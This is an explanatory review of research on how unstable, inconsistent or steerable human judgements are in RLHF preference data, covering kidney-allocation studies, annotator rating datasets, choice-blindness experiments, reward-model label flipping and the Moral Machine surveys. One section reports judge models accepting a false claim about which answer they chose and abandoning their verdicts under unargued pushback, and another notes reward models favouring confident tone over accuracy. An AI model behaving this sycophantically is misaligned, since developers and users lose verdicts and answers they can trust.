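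People with stable answers simplified their rules over time, relying on fewer features in later sessions and giving more weight to the one they considered most important. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is zero if a person's choices depend on a single feature and highest if all eight count equally. Entropy fell from session to session in both groups with stable answers.

People who were unstable on both measures used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people treated each pair as a new problem or answered partly at random. They also answered faster than the 55 people who wavered on the repeated pairs but kept roughly the same weights, which is some evidence that they thought less about their choices.

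The evidence for shifting weights is weaker than it looks. The researchers added up the changes between sessions, and a running total like this can only rise, so its growth is unsurprising. This group's weights did change more than other people's, but someone who answers partly at random will also appear to have different weights in each session, even if their values never change.

Neither pattern shows which answers a developer should use. The earlier answers are the better guide to what people value if they simplified their rules because they were tired, but the later ones are better if they worked out what mattered to them by making choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle this, because choices don't show why a person changed.

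People who completed all five sessions of the study also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers rated more features as important than their choices reflected, and this mismatch was larger than in the unstable groups. If they had decided that the other features didn't matter, they would presumably have said so, so their simpler rules look more like shortcuts. However, the difference between the groups was barely significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

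Unstable people were also harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

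When the researchers trained networks on each of the first four sessions, prediction errors for the least stable group clearly increased over the following sessions in three of the four cases. If these people had only wavered around fixed views, a network trained on the first session should have done about as badly on the second as on the fifth. The increase suggests that some of their views were changing, although growing carelessness would have the same effect.

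### Changing one's mind while explaining it

Researchers can study why people change their answers by asking them to think aloud. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans, who imagined they were on a hospital committee writing the rules for kidney transplants. The participants first said which features of a patient should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their reasons. Two of the pairs were controversial ones from the 2024 study, including the hard pair in the table above, where 12 of the 20 chose patient A.

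Four people changed their view of a feature while giving their reasons. Two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Another had said that working hours after the transplant were irrelevant, but then began to use them as a sign of the patient's future quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". The researchers see this as people learning their preferences by working through cases.

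Six people were unsure of their judgements, and some said they might choose differently if they knew more about the patients. Details missing from the question could lead people to contradict themselves even if their values had not changed. For example, some participants thought dependents mattered only if they were young, but the descriptions did not give the dependents' ages. Someone who pictured toddlers one day and teenagers another could apply the same rule and reach different verdicts.

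Other participants had rules that were steady but complicated. One counted only whether a patient had any dependents, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Another gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were similar in other ways. A statistical model that gives each feature a fixed weight cannot represent either rule, and may make the second look like a change of weights. Some of the model instability in the larger study could therefore come from this limitation of the models.

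The participant who changed their mind about working hours did so out of concern for the patient's welfare. Revising a principle when a case exposes a problem with it is an ordinary part of moral thinking. A system trained on this person's first statement would follow a view they abandoned later in the same conversation.

But a plausible reason does not prove that the person has learned something. If they went back to their first view a week later, with an equally plausible reason, it would be hard to say which view the system should follow. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not tell whether the new views lasted.

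Repeated choices could help separate a change of mind from noise. A person who has changed their mind should give one answer for a while and then the other, whereas someone who is unsure will switch back and forth. Response stability cannot distinguish the two, because it does not depend on the order of the answers. Five choices of A followed by five of B give a score of 50%, and so do ten choices that alternate between A and B. Contradictions within a session would be especially informative, because sessions in the larger study lasted about 22 minutes and few people change their moral outlook and then change it back in that time.

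### Chatbot replies scored twice

The kidney researchers repeated questions deliberately, while Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot conversations, and for near-repeats in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings. They used software to find similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same request twice and the researchers accepted looser matches, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

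Both figures are imperfect measures of how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same reply. In the others, the person had seen different replies to the same or nearly the same prompt and may simply have liked one better.

The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of requests. In four of the seven, the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other, so annotators were right to score them differently. In the three that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the score pairs differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave two wordings of a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems harm scores of 100 and 0.

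Annotators less often ranked two requests clearly the wrong way round. Among the four pairs with a real difference, they rated the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points in 8% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version.

For a stricter test, the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores in PRISM where the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were exactly the same, which left 44 cases. In one, a person wrote "Hello", the chatbot answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person scored a correct answer about geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, 89 one time and 15 another.

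Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and only 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. In one of the artefacts, a person gave scores of 1 and 47 on different occasions to the same reply, which merely repeated the user's question.

The researchers acknowledge that this sorting was a matter of interpretation. They did not know what the annotators were thinking, and they classified each exchange partly by its content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a real preference about them.

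The "Hello" scores may have another explanation. PRISM participants often saw a reply beside three others, so the same greeting could have scored higher when the other replies were worse. The 44 cases also cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

### Harm ratings and inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators' errors in PluriHarms do not cancel out, as they would tend to if the annotators were equally likely to score too high or too low. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

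The researchers also simulated the results a developer would get with only five annotators per request, counting a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent half of the annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

These results depend on an unusual definition of inconsistency. The dataset had no exact repeats, so the researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of requests that the person had rated. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings are no more alike within a theme than across themes.

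An annotator could have a high ratio for a good reason. One request in PluriHarms asks how a school records and shares grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. The researchers expected people to rate the second as more harmful. An annotator who draws distinctions like this within a theme will have a higher ratio than one who rates every request about privacy as equally dangerous. They will also have a lower average harm rating, because they recognise that some of the requests are harmless. The link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore partly reflect people judging each request on its merits.

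According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. Some of these requests were probably close to the threshold of 50, where almost any change in the panel could change the verdict. The simulation shows that the verdicts depend on which annotators a developer hires, but not that the consistent annotators were right.

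Developers could not easily have screened out the inconsistent annotators in advance. Annotators' ratios were spread along a continuum, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Age, education, politics, personality and similar traits explained little or none of the variation.

### Inattention and averaging

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattentive annotators are not the main cause, because the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and because the contradictions depend on the content and wording of the items. The kidney studies support this argument, since people spent longer on the answers that broke with their usual choice. Inattention is a more plausible explanation for the chatbot ratings. Someone who gives a middling score to a reply that only repeats the question has probably not read it, and the score of 10 for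 a friendly greeting could be a careless movement of the slider.

Another objection is that random errors average out in a large dataset, which is true if people have a real leaning. Suppose that each of 100 annotators prefers answer A but wavers, choosing it only 60% of the time. A majority of them would still pick A about 97% of the time. More elaborate statistical models can also account for differences in annotators' reliability.

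Ghafouri and colleagues answer that averaging does not help with non-attitudes and does not remove errors that push most people the same way. Their finding about lenient annotators supports this only weakly because of how they measured inconsistency. The two reactor requests are better evidence. The 91 people who rated both gave the first wording an average harm rating of 80 and the second 65. If the requests are equivalent, as the researchers judged, the wording alone moved the average by 15 points, and adding more annotators would not remove the difference.

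The researchers concede that nobody yet knows how common such effects are in the datasets companies use, or how much they change the finished models. They estimate that finding out by showing annotators 5% of the items a second time would add only $250 to a $5,000 project.

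## Experiments that change the wording, the display or the answer

Researchers who search an existing dataset for contradictions can only find them among the repeats and rewordings it already contains. Others have changed one feature of the annotator's task, such as the scoring method, the tone of the answers or the question, and measured how much the judgements shifted. Whether a shift reveals a flaw depends on whether the change should have mattered. Confident phrasing does not make a false statement more accurate, so it should not improve the statement's rating for accuracy, but a bad driver is a good reason to prefer a slower route.

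### Scores and choices

Psychologists had found that people can choose one bet and still put a higher price on the other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) looked for a similar conflict in preference data, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Thirteen annotators scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others picked the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Four people judged each item. The preferences implied by the scores matched the direct choices only 41% of the time. A judge model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did both tasks on 42,000 pairs, and its scores matched its choices 42% of the time.

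The two methods disagreed in about 60% of the human comparisons, mostly because of ties. In 45% of comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which isn't much of a contradiction, since two answers that both deserve a 5 may still differ slightly. The methods favoured opposite answers in only 14% of comparisons.

The scores and the choices also came from different people. Bansal and colleagues found 63% agreement among annotators who all used the choice method, giving half credit when only one of two judgments was a tie. Agreement between scores and choices, calculated the same way, is also about 63%. The change of method may therefore have added little to the ordinary disagreement between people.

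Dsouza and Kovatchev later avoided this problem because each of their students did both tasks. A student's scores and choice matched 60% of the time and favoured opposite answers 12% of the time. Leaving out the pairs that students disagreed about most made little difference. But the students did the two tasks on separate occasions and nobody did the same task twice, so some of the 12% may be the inconsistency that appears whenever people answer a question again.

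The method still matters to developers because it can change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, then had people compare the picks with answers from a stronger OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, Alpaca's unselected answers won 34% of the time, the score-trained model's picks won 39%, and the choice-trained model's picks won 45%. When people scored the answers instead, the two models' picks beat Alpaca's unselected answers by nearly the same amount, 5 and 4 percentage points.

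In one case, the annotators explained their judgments. Those choosing between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those scoring each answer separately marked the denser one down for straying from the instructions. Both criteria are fair, and each format seems to have made a different one stand out. This looks like a constructed preference, but it concerns the quality of an answer to an everyday request rather than anyone's moral views.

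### Confident and cautious answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many mistakes people find in it. The researchers had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. One group of annotators marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and a separate group scored the answers' overall quality. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

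| Tone of the answers | Answers in which annotators found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude answers in which the model refused the request. The researchers counted the most errors in the assertive answers, but annotators reported the fewest in them. Complex language had no such effect. Annotators found errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

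The researchers' sample works out to about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The gap between annotators and researchers is far larger and unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers knew what they were testing, and they admit their own ratings were not strictly unbiased.

Annotators were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked. Many presumably relied on their impression of the answer instead. This was a mistake by their own standards, because someone asked to find false statements does not want to be swayed by tone. But the flaw is in how they checked facts, and the experiment is not evidence that they value truth less than they claim.

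An earlier experiment in the same paper could give that impression. The researchers compared the overall scores of 900 answers with the errors that other annotators had marked in them. A refusal lowered the score most and factual errors lowered it much less, but the scorers may not have noticed those errors.

Assertive answers also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. People can reasonably prefer a confident style, but a reward model that learns this preference will reward confidence whether or not the answer is true. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model trained without it when the two models' answers were rated equally good. They treat this result as preliminary because the models differ in other ways.

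### The numbers, the training and the question

Hosking and colleagues also noticed that when annotators went through a checklist of specific errors before scoring an answer, their scores followed those errors more closely. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to produce such effects, so that people's choices would fit the formula an RLHF system uses to interpret them.

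Participants learned a simple driving game in which each move usually costs a point, a coin is worth one point, reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. They then compared pairs of short paths, most three moves long.

Such a path can be judged by the points it collects or by the quality of its decisions. Suppose the best final score available from the starting square is 45. Path A picks up a coin while driving away from the destination. It scores −2 and can still gain at most 43, which makes 41. Path B heads straight for the destination, scores −3 and can still gain 48, which makes 45. A has the higher score so far, but it has thrown away four points. The researchers call this loss regret:

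regret = best final score from the start − (score so far + best score still to come).

Most RLHF systems assume that people judge by the score so far. The researchers tried three ways to steer people towards either that rule or the rule of least regret.

1. Show the numbers. The screen displayed each path's score or its regret, with no instruction to use it. About 40 people saw each version, and a similar number saw no figures.
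2. Train the annotators. Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on examples with corrections and then judged 50 pairs. Ten others had no such training.
3. Change the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points to the score, and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points to regret.

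The table gives the share of choices that followed each rule, first without steering and then with it.

| Method | Score so far: unsteered | Score so far: steered | Least regret: unsteered | Least regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect, but developers can't normally do this, because they would already need to know the values they are trying to learn. The reworded question moved people towards the score by about ten points and had no clear effect on regret. In a harder version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, neither of two reworded questions moved people significantly towards the intended rule, and one moved them towards the other rule.

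After training, participants answered "which path has the highest score so far?", or the equivalent for regret, instead of saying which path they preferred, so the training result mainly shows how well they could do the calculation. Afterwards, those trained to use the score rated how often they agreed with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret. A developer can therefore get orderly data from people who only half accept the rule they are following. In a different game with a spaceship, people trained on the score still applied it in 86% of choices, against 60% without training, but training on regret made no difference. The researchers suspect that the harder regret calculation had tired people out.

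The evidence on wording is weak. The ten-point shift comes from comparing nine people with nine others, so one or two unusual participants could account for much of it. The statistical tests also treated these people's roughly 870 answers as if they were independent. The researchers had excluded 33 of the 60 participants in that experiment for poor understanding of the game or inattention.

Participants' values could hardly have changed in these experiments, because the researchers had told them how many points everything was worth. The fault is in the question "Which path do you prefer?", which people can answer by looking back at the results or ahead to the destination. The right remedy is a more precise question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that these two ways of answering largely coincide when annotators judge a single chatbot response, so the distinction matters most for tasks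 with many steps.

### Beliefs about the system

A fast road along a cliff is a good choice only for a skilled driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that annotators' judgements of an AI system's behaviour similarly depend partly on how capable they think the system is.

The researchers recruited 259 people for a study with a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of a car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair the car drove legally along the same route, but in one clip it drove faster and left less room for error.

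People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe driving. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which the researchers call small. It means that, ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the safe-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

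The analysis covers 138 people, 46 per group, because many failed the attention checks and the researchers removed eight more to make the groups equal. They also counted only answers given with extreme confidence, reasoning that less confident ones often come from people who are rushing. This filter could distort the comparison. If the crash video made people surer of their cautious choices and less sure of their daring ones, the filter would remove more of the daring choices from that group even if the video hadn't changed anyone's choice.

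The effect, if real, is consistent with a stable set of values. Someone who wants to arrive quickly and safely has reason to prefer faster driving from a better driver. But a developer who sees only the choice cannot tell whether the annotator dislikes risk or thinks the car drives badly.

Dandekar and colleagues also used simulated annotators to test which beliefs about an agent's abilities lead to the best-trained agent. In a small grid with cliffs, an agent that never slipped did best when annotators assumed it never slipped, with an average score of 7.9. When the agent moved at random half the time, that assumption gave −8.5, while a correct estimate of how often it slipped gave −7.4. But when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, assuming it never slipped still gave the best result. The researchers suggest showing annotators typical examples of what the system can currently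 do, and warn that choosing misleading examples would be manipulation.

Annotators also answer differently when they know they are training something. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. They may have been expressing their values more carefully than usual, but they taught the system to behave differently from how they would have behaved themselves.

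### Swapped answers

In a choice-blindness experiment, people choose between two options, then the experimenter secretly swaps their choice for the one they rejected and asks them to explain why they chose it. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference data.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's preference dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so by this measure 91% went unnoticed. Thirty-nine of the 50 people objected to none of their four swaps.

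One pair of answers addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the one explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and had become associated with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after "the moon and the sun". The participant praised this answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

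This participant seems to have been completely fooled, but most were not. Wu had language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand. Only 21% described the substituted answer. Another 34.5% described the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. These people apparently remembered what they had liked, and may have skimmed the page or taken the swap for a glitch. A further 35.5% were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine people who had not objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

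A participant who misses a swap may therefore still have a preference. A diner who orders soup and eats stew without complaint may have preferred the soup but been distracted or polite. Wu's participants saw only one answer on the second page, with no label showing whether it had been on the left or the right, and they had read 40 unfamiliar texts in all. The experiment tests memory and attention as much as preference. A direct test would show the same pair again later and ask for a fresh choice, which Wu lists as future work.

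Participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, which is some evidence that the preferences were weak. But many pairs in that dataset contain two poor answers or two nearly equal ones, so weak preferences may have been appropriate.

An annotator's failure to object to a swap does not mean that the developer receives a corrupted label, although Wu argues that it does. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the platform records each choice when the person makes it. In this experiment, that record would have been correct all 200 times. The study does undermine one common safeguard, asking annotators to explain their choices. A fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone had that reason when they chose, or even that they chose that answer.

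### Judge models told that they chose the other answer

Developers who distrust annotators can use judge models instead. Wu tested fifteen such models on 200 pairs of answers each. Each model first chose an answer and gave its reasons. Wu then congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

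The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them initially state their choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models remained almost perfect, so not all judge models have this weakness.

Open disagreement had a much greater effect. In another version, the message correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, then said the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. About half of the thirteen models with usable data switched at least 91% of the time. Switching can be reasonable on a matter of taste, but here the message offered no argument. A judge model's verdict may therefore depend on whether the request hints at the expected answer. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and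 Claude Haiku 4.5, are not among the strongest now available, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Flipped labels

Wu's third experiment measured how much wrong labels damage a reward model. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on pairs with unaltered labels.

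In the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong. In the larger model, it fell by half when about 33% were wrong. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, changed little. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

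The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. If a share p of annotators prefers A, and a share s of labels is then reversed at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

Suppose A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, so that 88% of labels favour A. Reversing 20% of the labels lowers this to 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 73%, which corresponds to a gap of 1 point. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed.

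A reward model should learn a smaller gap from less reliable labels, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that the model has become worse at choosing. Other measurements do show damage. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model switched which answer it scored higher in 20% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by much less because some of those switches made the model agree with the human label.

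Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on unaltered labels. Picking helped less as more labels were reversed, and didn't help at all at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The reward model trained on those uninformative labels still gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, but that is bound to happen when taking the highest of more numbers. Its scores also tended to rise with the length of the answer, so they weren't random.

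Labels on close cases mattered most. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed the smaller model's preference in 40% of test pairs, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps changed it in 23%. People also waver most on close cases, as the kidney studies found, so Wu concludes that unstable preferences may do more harm than random errors. But the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group. An undecided annotator would pick each answer about half the time, which would weaken the signal without reversing it.

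These experiments don't measure how many labels in real datasets are wrong, and the 91% from the swap experiment is not an estimate of that. Wu roughly estimates, from how often Anthropic's annotators agreed with its researchers, that 10–15% of the labels were unreliable before any were reversed. Commercial reward models are also much larger than the two in the experiment, and the larger of those two tolerated twice as many errors.

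### Swapped moral opinions

Participants in Wu's experiment mostly judged the quality of chatbot answers, on subjects such as the morning star that few people have deep convictions about. Wu cites a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg that tried swaps on opinions people care about, using a survey form that secretly reversed their answers to moral questions. People noticed between a third and a half of these reversals, far more than with faces or chatbot answers, which suggests that many had a view to compare with what was on the page. But some who missed a reversal went on to argue for the opposite of what they had just said about a contested issue.

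Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a flaw in people's values. The participants were judging right and wrong, and a trick with a form led some of them to defend the opposite of the view they had given. But they may have trusted the form more than their memory, or assumed they had misread the question the first time, and either mistake should leave their underlying view intact. Wu cites a later experiment on political attitudes in which the underlying views apparently did change, because people whose answers had been reversed also shifted in how they intended to vote. Some of them seem to have worked out what they believed partly from the answers they thought they had given.

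## Mass surveys of moral dilemmas

Researchers have also surveyed very large numbers of people about life-and-death choices, most often ones a driverless car might face. A car that cannot avoid a crash may have to hit one person or another, and its makers have to decide in advance what it should do. Unlike most ratings of chatbot answers, the responses to these surveys are plainly moral judgments.

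### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

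The third survey asked people to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on the whole. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at the cost of 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car programmed to kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

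The same people gave both answers, so a split between altruists and egoists cannot explain these results. The two answers are not strictly contradictory, since someone can also support higher taxes without sending the government extra money. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is better off in a car that protects its passengers.

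However, people who support higher taxes usually want the law to make everyone pay, whereas these respondents did not want the law to require the cars they approved of. Even when the sacrifice would save ten lives, their average agreement with legally enforcing it was about 40 out of 100. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. The researchers warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. A developer who followed people's moral judgments would build a different car from one who followed the same people's purchases.

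Viewpoint also matters in more ordinary engineering decisions. Suppose a car's vision software estimates a 60% chance that a patch of the image is empty street and a 40% chance that it is a dog. If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, treating the patch as street has an expected harm of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and treating it as a dog has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the car should assume it is a dog. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, collected 5,045 proposals from the public for how heavily to weight such mistakes. People who answered as passengers weighted them significantly differently from people who answered as other road users, and the differences affected how reliably the software would detect pedestrians close to the car. Standard software treats every mistake as equally bad, so engineers who don't consider the question adopt that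 judgment by default.

People may also apply a different standard when asked who is to blame after a crash than when asked what the car should do. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people considered the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people are biased towards blaming driverless cars, and that language models share the bias.

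### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team based at MIT opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Each dilemma shows a car with failed brakes that can stay on course or swerve. Either outcome kills one group of up to five characters and spares another. Users answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on an outcome, and a session has 13 dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

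The website varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a group's probability of being spared, averaged over everything else. The figure for age was 0.49, which means that when one group was young and the other old, users spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

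The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also tended to spare people crossing legally. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status, for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and for letting the car stay on course. Nearly half a million users filled in a questionnaire about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these factors reversed any preference.

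Answers varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters.

| Cluster | Includes | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Closer to the global pattern |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
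| Southern | Latin America, France and some French territories | Stronger preference for the young, for women, for fit people and for high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

Some of these differences look legitimate. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, perhaps because jaywalking is normal where they live. People from countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more strongly, which is harder to see as legitimate. The researchers suggest that daily experience of inequality may have influenced people's moral preferences.

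Participants were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues caution policymakers against treating the results as definitive evidence of what a society wants. The website also drew most of its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. The dataset therefore cannot show whether people would repeat their answers, which the much smaller kidney studies could show.

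In 2017 a German ethics commission published rules for automated driving. One gives human life priority over animal life, as the website's users did. Another prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the users' preference for sparing the young, one of their three strongest. Awad and colleagues do not say that governments should follow the users, but they expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children under such a rule. In the Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, a collection of expert reactions, a member of the commission gave the rule legal backing by pointing out that the German constitution forbids discriminatory laws. The member added that German law does not allow the state to sacrifice the passengers of a hijacked plane to save more people on the ground.

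### Adding an option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave users no way to say that sex or status should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK about one feature at a time. About half of them had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save women. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% did. About 80% of the people given this third option chose equal treatment for children and elderly people.

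In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine's creators objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third, equal treatment, did not, although it could just as accurately have said that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study, in which the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status.

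The reply also included unpublished data from the website. After their 13 decisions, users could adjust a slider for each feature to show how much it should count, with the midpoint meaning not at all. More than 585,000 people did so. The table compares the three methods.

| Feature | Forced choices on the website | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or fewer lives | Strong preference for more | Most often save more | Favour more |
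| Young or old | Strong preference for the young | About 80% equal (first wording) | Favour the young |
| Lawful or jaywalking | Strong preference for the lawful | 53.1% save the lawful (second wording) | Favour the lawful |
| High or low status | Preference for high status | 84.7% ignore status (second wording) | Most often equal |
| Fit or less fit | Weak preference for the fit | 88.8% ignore fitness (second wording) | Most often equal |
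| Women or men | Weak preference for women | 92.6% ignore sex (second wording) | Most often equal |

The results of the three methods all favor saving more lives and roughly agree in giving sex and fitness little or no weight, but they differ on age. The slider numbers are weaker evidence here than they look, because each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the 13 decisions. Users may have moved the sliders too little from that starting point, as people do when they price bets.

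Status is different, because users moved away from that starting point. Their decisions favoured executives over homeless people, but when they could say how much status should count, their most common answer was that it shouldn't count at all. This fits one of the standards for a flaw in people's values, since something they themselves consider irrelevant swayed them. The creators of the Moral Machine call it an implicit bias and expect users would be unhappy if a car acted on it.

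### One dilemma asked two ways

A forced choice can produce a preference that almost nobody would endorse. Suppose a car's brakes fail with a man in one lane and a woman in the other, and 100 people have to choose which to save. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that about 88 will choose the woman. The Bradley–Terry model converts that 88% into a two-point gap in favour of saving women.

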